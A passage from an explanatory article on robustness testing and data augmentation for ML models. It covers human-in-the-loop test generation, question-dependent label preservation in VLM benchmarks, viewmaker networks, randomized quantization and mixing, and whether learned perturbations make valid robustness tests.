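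People make invalid tests as well. The participants without technical training looked for acceptable political statements that a classifier labeled toxic. Other people confirmed their tests only half as often when they wrote for the opposing political side as when they wrote for their own. Involving a person therefore doesn't ensure valid tests if that person doesn't know how the affected group would write.

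Newer models can do some of this work with less supervision. In *Brittlebench*, three experts rated GPT-4o's paraphrases from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. This isn't evidence that AdaTest's human step has become unnecessary, because rewording a question with a known answer is much easier than inventing a new test and its correct answer.

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from training a model that finds tasks in emails and meeting notes. A company team had used GPT-3 to write extra training data for the model. One member then spent about three hours with AdaTest, retraining the model on its failures and testing it again. On two new datasets, the model's F1 scores, which penalise both missed tasks and false detections, were 77.3 and 76.5 after the AdaTest work, compared with 65.6 and 66.0 with the team's GPT-3 data.

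Retesting mattered because the first fix often taught the model a shortcut. After training on neutral statements about immigration, for example, a sentiment model began to label strongly negative ones neutral too. Template data also taught shortcuts. Training on CheckList's template examples lowered a model's accuracy on a set of tricky question pairs from 44.4% to 32.9%, while training on AdaTest examples raised it to 53.8%.

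Later tools still rely on human judgement but use it differently. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) adds a "Not sure" option for tests whose correct answer is unclear, so users don't have to mark them pass or fail. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) applies the approach to images. The user describes a group of pictures in words, a search tool finds matching ones in a web collection, and the user labels the results. Using existing pictures avoids the artefacts of generated ones.

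*AdaT²* (2026) moves further towards automation, generating tests for customer-service agents in areas such as airlines and banking. It reports the share of its tests that are valid and compares it with the share from direct generation. That is a better basis for judging an automatic method than the number of failures it finds.

### When the question decides what is valid

For a model that answers questions about images, the image alone doesn't determine whether a perturbation is label-preserving. The same change can be fair for one question and unfair for another:

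| Question | Colour shift | Left-right mirroring | Mild blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many dogs are there? | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| What colour is the car? | Changes the answer | Fair | Fair |
| Is the dog to the left of the cat? | Fair | Reverses the answer | Fair |
| What does the small sign say? | Fair | Makes the text hard to read | May remove the answer |

A colour shift matters only if the question depends on colour, but the dependence can be indirect, as with "May the driver go?" asked about an image of a traffic light. If a colour shift changes a chart's lines and legend together, a reader can still find the company with the highest sales, but a question about "the blue line" no longer works. Converting the chart to greyscale may make two lines look the same.

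*VLM-RobustBench* shows how much this can affect results. It takes many of its corruptions from ImageNet-C and adds others, such as resizing, rotation and watermarks, for a total of 133 settings. The main results come from testing nine open-weight models on 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which requires more specialised knowledge and reasoning. The questions and answers stay the same in every setting.

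Inverting the colours lowered average accuracy by 10.1 points on MMBench and by 1.4 on MMMU-Pro. The researchers infer that perception tasks, unlike reasoning tasks, depend on absolute colours. If some MMBench questions ask about colour, though, inversion makes their recorded answers wrong. Turning the images upside down lowered MMBench accuracy more than 39 of the 42 corruptions did at their highest severity, but it raises the same problem for questions about what is above or below something. Sorting the questions by what they ask would show how much of each loss comes from real errors.

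Models also rely on the image less on MMMU-Pro. The benchmark measures this by removing the image altogether:

visual gain = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

relative corruption error = (accuracy with the clean image − accuracy with the perturbed image) / visual gain

A value of 100% means that a perturbation removed all the benefit of having an image. The visual gain averaged 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so inversion removed about 22% of the benefit on MMBench and 12% on MMMU-Pro. These shares differ by less than a factor of two, whereas the raw losses differ by a factor of seven.

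The apparent strength of a perturbation was a poor predictor of its effect. On MMBench, the mildest frosted-glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, while the strongest darkening lowered them by only 1.6. Elastic distortion and enlarging the image by resampling caused some of the biggest losses, up to 34 points. Depending on the model, 64% to 91% of the 42 mildest settings lowered the MMBench score by no more than one point. An average over all the settings would obscure the few that cause serious failures, so the benchmark also reports each model's worst case.

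On MMMU-Pro, the smallest Qwen model was slightly more accurate with perturbed images than with clean ones, giving it a negative mean relative corruption error (−6.8%). Its visual gain there was only 7.1 points, so the improvement was about half a point, or fewer than three questions. That difference could easily be due to chance. Perturbing the image is a weak test when a model hardly needs it to answer, so testers will learn more from questions that require the image.

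## Perturbations designed for any kind of data

Speech, point clouds and text each needed a new list of perturbations because few of the operations used on photographs made sense for them. A new kind of sensor would need its own list too. Several methods are meant to avoid this work by changing the numbers in an input regardless of what those numbers represent. They were designed for training, mostly by contrastive learning, so unless stated otherwise, the scores below come from models trained with perturbed data and tested on unperturbed data.

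### Viewmaker networks

Tamkin, Wu and Goodman (2020), in *Viewmaker Networks*, trained two networks against each other. The encoder turns an input into an internal representation, and the viewmaker alters the inputs that the encoder receives. Training repeats these steps:

1. The viewmaker takes an input and some random numbers, and outputs a change for every number in the input.
2. A formula rescales this change to a fixed total size and adds it to the input.
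3. The viewmaker makes a second copy in the same way, with new random numbers.
4. The encoder's parameters move towards giving the two copies similar representations, and copies of different inputs dissimilar ones.
5. The viewmaker's parameters move in the opposite direction, so that the encoder's task becomes harder.

Without a limit on size, the viewmaker could erase the input and the encoder would learn nothing. If the input x contains n numbers and the viewmaker outputs the change P, the altered input is

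x′ = x + (ε × n / ‖P‖₁) × P

where ‖P‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in P. The average change per number is always ε, the distortion budget, which people choose. For images, a last step cuts off values below 0 or above 1.

Suppose the input is (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), the budget is 0.1, and the viewmaker outputs (2, −1, 3). The absolute values add up to 6, and the budget allows a total change of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so the formula multiplies the output by 0.3/6 = 0.05. The change is (0.1, −0.05, 0.15), and the altered input is (0.3, 0.45, 1.05). In an image, the last value would be reduced to 1.

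The viewmaker can spread its budget thinly or concentrate it in one place. With the budget of 0.05 used for CIFAR-10, the total for one photograph is 0.05 × 3,072 ≈ 154, enough to turn about 51 of its 1,024 pixels from black to white. Tramèr and colleagues typically changed only about 25 pixels when they turned one handwritten digit into another.

### Results on photographs, speech and sensors

After this training, Tamkin and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a simple classifier on its representations. The table compares the viewmaker with the best hand-built augmentations they tried for each task:

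| Task | Hand-built | Viewmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs, CIFAR-10 | 86.2% | 84.5% |
| Spoken digits | 63.9% | 93.3% |
| Spoken commands, Google | 31.9% | 47.4% |
| Speaker identification, VoxCeleb | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Speaker identification, LibriSpeech | 97.1% | 88.3% |
| Activities, wearable sensors | 74.6% | 91.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the viewmaker performed nearly as well as a set of crops, flips, blur and colour changes that researchers had refined over years. Random noise of the same total size reached only 52.0%, so the adversarial training matters. On 11 other image tasks, the viewmaker did better than the hand-built set on five and worse on six. With a second contrastive method, it did better on three and worse on seven.

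The viewmaker has an advantage on data where cropping makes little sense. The researchers built training images from the corners of four different photographs, so that two crops of one image often had nothing in common. After this training, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was 68.8% with the viewmaker and 63.3% with the hand-built set. Adding the viewmaker to only part of the hand-built set, crops and flips, raised accuracy from 73.2% to 83.1%, but adding it to the full set brought no gain.

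For speech, the hand-built augmentations were SpecAugment's masks and a set of changes to the waveform. Across seven tasks, the viewmaker beat the better of the two by about 9 points on average, or about 5 points if spoken digits are excluded. On LibriSpeech speaker identification, it scored 9 points lower. The encoder had also trained on LibriSpeech recordings, and the researchers suspect that speakers in them are easy to recognise from their microphones or background noise. A viewmaker that hid those clues would lower the score, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

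The sensor result looks impressive partly because it was compared with a weak baseline, the 74.6% from masks borrowed from speech. *LEAVES* (Yu, Yang and Sano, 2022) compared a viewmaker with noise, scaling, warping and shuffling written for time series, using the same activity data and three collections of medical signals. The hand-written operations did slightly better on all four datasets, for example 92.2% to 91.5% on activities. The gaps were at most 1.5 points, and tuning may account for some of them, because Yu and colleagues tried five strengths for the hand-written operations.

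A viewmaker needs tuning too. On the activity data, raising the budget from 0.02 to 0.5 increased accuracy from 83.0% to 91.3%, but at a budget of 2.0 accuracy fell to 9.1%, about what guessing among the 12 activities would give. Training with a viewmaker also took about 50% longer and used twice the graphics memory.

### The robustness test on CIFAR-10-C

Tamkin and colleagues also tested the finished CIFAR-10 classifiers for robustness, using CIFAR-10-C, the version of ImageNet-C for small photographs:

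| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewmaker | 84.5% | 71.4% | 13.1 |
| Hand-built | 86.2% | 77.1% | 9.1 |
| Both | 86.3% | 79.8% | 6.5 |

The comparison between the first two rows is biased towards the hand-built set, which includes blur and changes of brightness and contrast. CIFAR-10-C tests all of these, so the second classifier had already trained on similar perturbations. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because both classifiers had this advantage. Adding the viewmaker raised accuracy under corruption by 2.7 points, with the clearest improvements on noise and frosted-glass blur. It didn't improve accuracy on clean images, so a generally more accurate classifier can't explain the difference.

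In this experiment, the viewmaker altered only the training data, and people designed the test perturbations. The results therefore give some reason to train with a viewmaker, but they don't show how well its perturbations would work as a robustness test.

### Randomized quantization

Wu, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Quantization*, avoid a second network altogether and instead round the data in a random way. They treat each channel of an input separately. A channel is one of the values recorded at every position, such as the amount of red in a photograph or the loudness of one frequency band in a spectrogram. The method draws random cut points between the channel's lowest and highest values, which divides the range into bins. It then replaces all the values in a bin with one random value from that bin:

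q(x) = yᵢ if aᵢ ≤ x < aᵢ₊₁

where aᵢ and aᵢ₊₁ are the edges of bin i, and yᵢ is its random value. Suppose a channel contains 0.10, 0.20, 0.55 and 0.90, with cuts at 0.4 and 0.7. The result might be 0.27, 0.27, 0.62 and 0.81. The difference between the first two values disappears, but the larger differences survive.

The researchers trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet without labels for 100 passes and then fitted a simple classifier:

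| Augmentations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Central crop only | 10.1% |
| Central crop and blending with other images | 32.7% |
| Central crop and randomized quantization | 42.9% |
| Random crops | 50.0% |
| Random crops and blending | 57.2% |
| Random crops and colour changes | 60.1% |
| Random crops and randomized quantization | 67.9% |
| Full hand-built set | 68.9% |

Used alone, randomized quantization trails image-specific augmentations by 26 points. The gap shrinks to one point only when random crops, which are themselves an image operation, are added. The method can therefore nearly replace the rest of the hand-built set (colour changes, greyscale, blur and solarization), but not the crops. Much of the benefit comes from the randomness. With evenly spaced bins and no random values, accuracy with random crops was 54.8%.

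Randomized quantization also worked alongside existing augmentations on sound and point clouds. For sound, Wu and colleagues kept random crops of the spectrogram and replaced blending with quantization, which raised the average over six tasks from 77.8% to 79.6%. For point clouds, they added quantization to the usual augmentations. Accuracy on ModelNet40 rose from 61.5% to 66.7% when the classifier had 1% of the labels, but only from 90.3% to 90.5% when it had all of them.

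They also had to choose the number of bins for each modality. Eight worked best for photographs, and they used five for sound. For point clouds they used 30, because coarse rounding of coordinates badly distorts a shape.

### Mixing, and why text needs vectors

The blending in that table is an example of mixing, the other common approach. It combines two inputs a and b:

mixture = λ × a + (1 − λ) × b

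In this version, λ is a random number between 0.5 and 1. The encoder learns to place the mixture close to both originals, in proportion to each one's share of the mixture.

Two photographs or two sounds can be blended directly, but two words can't, because a language model stores each token as an arbitrary number in a vocabulary list. If "cat" is number 200 and "dog" is number 400, number 300 might be an unrelated word such as "Tuesday". Rounding a fractional result to the nearest token number fails for the same reason. The methods therefore use an embedding layer to convert each token into a vector (a list of numbers that can vary continuously), then perturb the vectors.

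Tamkin, Liu and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *DABS*, a benchmark of seven kinds of data. The model and training method must be the same for every kind, except for the embedding layer. They proposed the training methods e-Mix, which mixes the vectors of different inputs, and ShED, which shuffles 15% of the vectors within an input and trains the model to detect which ones moved.

The table gives average scores, mostly accuracy, for six kinds of data. The last column comes from Wu and colleagues, who applied randomized quantization to the same vectors:

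| Data | No training | e-Mix | ShED | Randomized quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 9.9 | 25.6 | 17.9 | 32.1 |
| Speech | 24.9 | 41.8 | 36.5 | 44.5 |
| Wearable sensors | 69.8 | 79.5 | 88.7 | 84.9 |
| Chest X-rays | 68.1 | 72.4 | 74.5 | 73.4 |
| English text | 42.3 | 44.1 | 48.4 | 44.7 |
| Text in seven languages | 58.1 | 59.9 | 56.2 | – |

No method was best on everything. Mixing and rounding helped a lot with photographs and speech, but on English text they gained only about 2 points over an untrained network. ShED did better there, perhaps because it adapts a method originally developed for text.

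Results conflict for the seventh kind of data, images with captions. The table in *DABS* shows a small gain with e-Mix, from 51.4 to 54.3, although the paper's text says that training appeared to hurt. Wu and colleagues report that e-Mix lowered the score from 57.5 to 48.9 and that their own method lowered it to 54.5.

### Changes inside a model's representation

Some methods change the representation that a network has computed from the input. *MODALS* applies four general operations to these representations for text, tables, time series and images, and tunes the operations with an automatic search. One operation moves an example towards a difficult example of the same class. Another adds the difference between two examples of a class to a third.

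*Learning Multimodal Data Augmentation in Feature Space* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to generate perturbations for inputs that combine several modalities. Altering one part of such an input can break its link with another. For example, if a caption describes an aeroplane flying a loop, cropping the loop out of the photograph makes the caption wrong. The method, LeMDA, alters the representations of all the parts together, just before the model combines them.

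The network that makes the changes is trained to increase the model's error while keeping the model's prediction close to the one for the unaltered input. The second objective applies only when the model is confident, since a low-confidence prediction is a poor guide to the right answer. LeMDA improved results on all eight datasets, by 0.4 to 6 points. It raised accuracy in classifying memes as hateful or not from 69.4% to 75.6%. A mixing method designed for images with text reached 75.1% on the same task.

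Liu and colleagues also tried limiting the distance between the original and altered representations, as a viewmaker does with inputs. Accuracy on the memes was 74.7% with this limit and 74.3% with no restriction. They explain that two changes of equal size can have very different effects, because one may cross the boundary between two classes while the other does not.

### What people still have to choose

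All of these methods still depend on people choosing how to represent the data as numbers, which determines the perturbations that a small change can produce. When Tamkin and colleagues let the viewmaker alter an image's frequencies instead of its pixels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 84.5% to 74.4%. A viewmaker that adds values to a heart trace can change its height at every moment but can't easily move a beat earlier or later, so Yu and colleagues included operations that distort time.

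People also choose how to measure the size of a change. Tamkin and colleagues got their best results by adding up absolute differences, which allows large changes to small parts of the input. A limit on the largest single difference would have ruled out those changes.

The perturbation budget doesn't carry over between modalities. For photographs, a budget of 0.05 means an average change of 5% of the brightness range. For speech, the researchers first rescaled each spectrogram, so 0.05 means a twentieth of a standard deviation. The best result on sensor data used a budget ten times as large.

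Later work has mostly adapted these ideas to particular kinds of data. *Multispectral Contrastive Learning with Viewmaker Networks* (2023) adds a variant that rewards variety among the altered copies. *Time Series Viewmakers for Robust Disruption Prediction* (2024) redesigns the viewmaker for time series. In both, people still set the budget by hand. In *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Cui, Wen and Wang (2025) prove a limit on a model's error that depends explicitly on a trade-off in the augmentation, which could eventually help people choose an augmentation.

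Simple hand-written operations are still used for new modalities. *Self-supervised Radio Representation Learning* (2025) trained a model on radio signals and measured its error in estimating the direction a signal came from. The average error was 30.43 without augmentation, 8.94 when training dropped the data from some antennas, and 7.43 when it set some values to zero. Dropping an antenna would also be a sensible robustness test, because antennas can fail.

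### Could these perturbations serve as tests?

A viewmaker makes inputs harder, produces endless variations and has a budget that could act as a severity setting, all of which seem useful for testing. However, keeping a change within that budget does not guarantee that it preserves the label.

In *Feature Dropout*, Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) showed that viewmakers often destroy the information needed to identify what an input contains. They pasted digits, letters or shapes onto CIFAR-10 photographs and trained encoders on the results. The viewmaker drew extra strokes over the digits, letter-like marks over the letters and squares around the shapes, often making them hard to recognise. In recordings of spoken digits over background noise, it targeted the narrow band of frequencies that contained the speech. When the researchers altered images 1,200 times, the copies fell into two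 groups, one in which the pasted object was still recognisable and one in which it was not.

Training still worked well. For photographs with digits, a classifier using the viewmaker's encoder identified 94.3% of the digits and 69.3% of the photographed objects, compared with 86.7% and 58.8% for hand-built augmentations. The researchers suggest that hiding the easiest feature some of the time makes the encoder learn the others too. They support this with a simplified mathematical model in which adding noise to the easiest feature can speed up learning of the others. Making digits unreadable has no such benefit in a robustness test.

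The same problem appeared in heart traces. Yu and colleagues ran an automatic quality check, which rated 49.5% of the viewmaker's traces unacceptable, compared with 3.2% of the originals. Suppose 49.5% of the traces in a test are unreadable, and two detectors guess between two answers on those. If one detector is right on 95% of the readable traces and the other on 85%, they score about 73% and 68% overall, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 5.

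The paper's own method, LEAVES, produced only 3.6% unacceptable traces. It learns roughly 20 settings for five hand-written operations, so its perturbations form a searched family and have names. But one of the operations is shuffling, so a trace that passes the quality check may still have lost its rhythm.

A smaller budget would make fewer labels wrong, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a measure of size that is always consistent with the correct labels is as hard as solving the task. LeMDA doesn't solve the problem either, because it discourages changes that alter the model's answer, which are the changes a robustness test is meant to find.

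Most of these changes are also unlikely to occur in use. A viewmaker is trained to exploit an encoder's weaknesses, so its changes are adversarial. Applying a trained viewmaker to a different model makes the test repeatable but doesn't make the changes more likely. Randomized quantization is closer to a real fault, since cheap equipment records fewer distinct levels, but the equipment's levels are usually fixed, while randomized quantization redraws them for each input. An altered vector inside a language model may not correspond to any sentence, in which case no user could type it and nobody could check its label.

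A failure under a viewmaker would also be hard to act on. If a speech recogniser loses 10 points under added echo, its developers can collect recordings from echoing rooms. If it loses 10 points under a viewmaker, they don't know what data to collect. For now, viewmakers may be most useful for exploration, such as with a sensor that nobody has written perturbations for. An engineer could look at what the viewmaker changed when a model failed, and then write a named perturbation if the change resembles a real fault.

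To justify more than that, a validation study would need data with real faults, such as heart traces recorded through loose electrodes. The researchers would train the viewmaker, choose the budgets and save the perturbed items before seeing the models under test. Specialists would then label perturbed and unperturbed items without knowing the original labels. This is hardest for unfamiliar sensor data, where a general method would be most useful, and easiest for photographs and speech, which already have good hand-built families.

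The scores would also have to predict which models perform best under the real faults better than accuracy on clean data does. The comparison should include random noise of the same size and a short hand-built list, because both take fewer resources than training a viewmaker. The models should include some that differ greatly from the encoder the viewmaker trained against. Finally, the researchers would need to repeat the study on a new modality, setting the budget by a rule fixed in advance. If they had to retune the budget based on the results, the method would still depend on someone who already knew what a fair test looked like.
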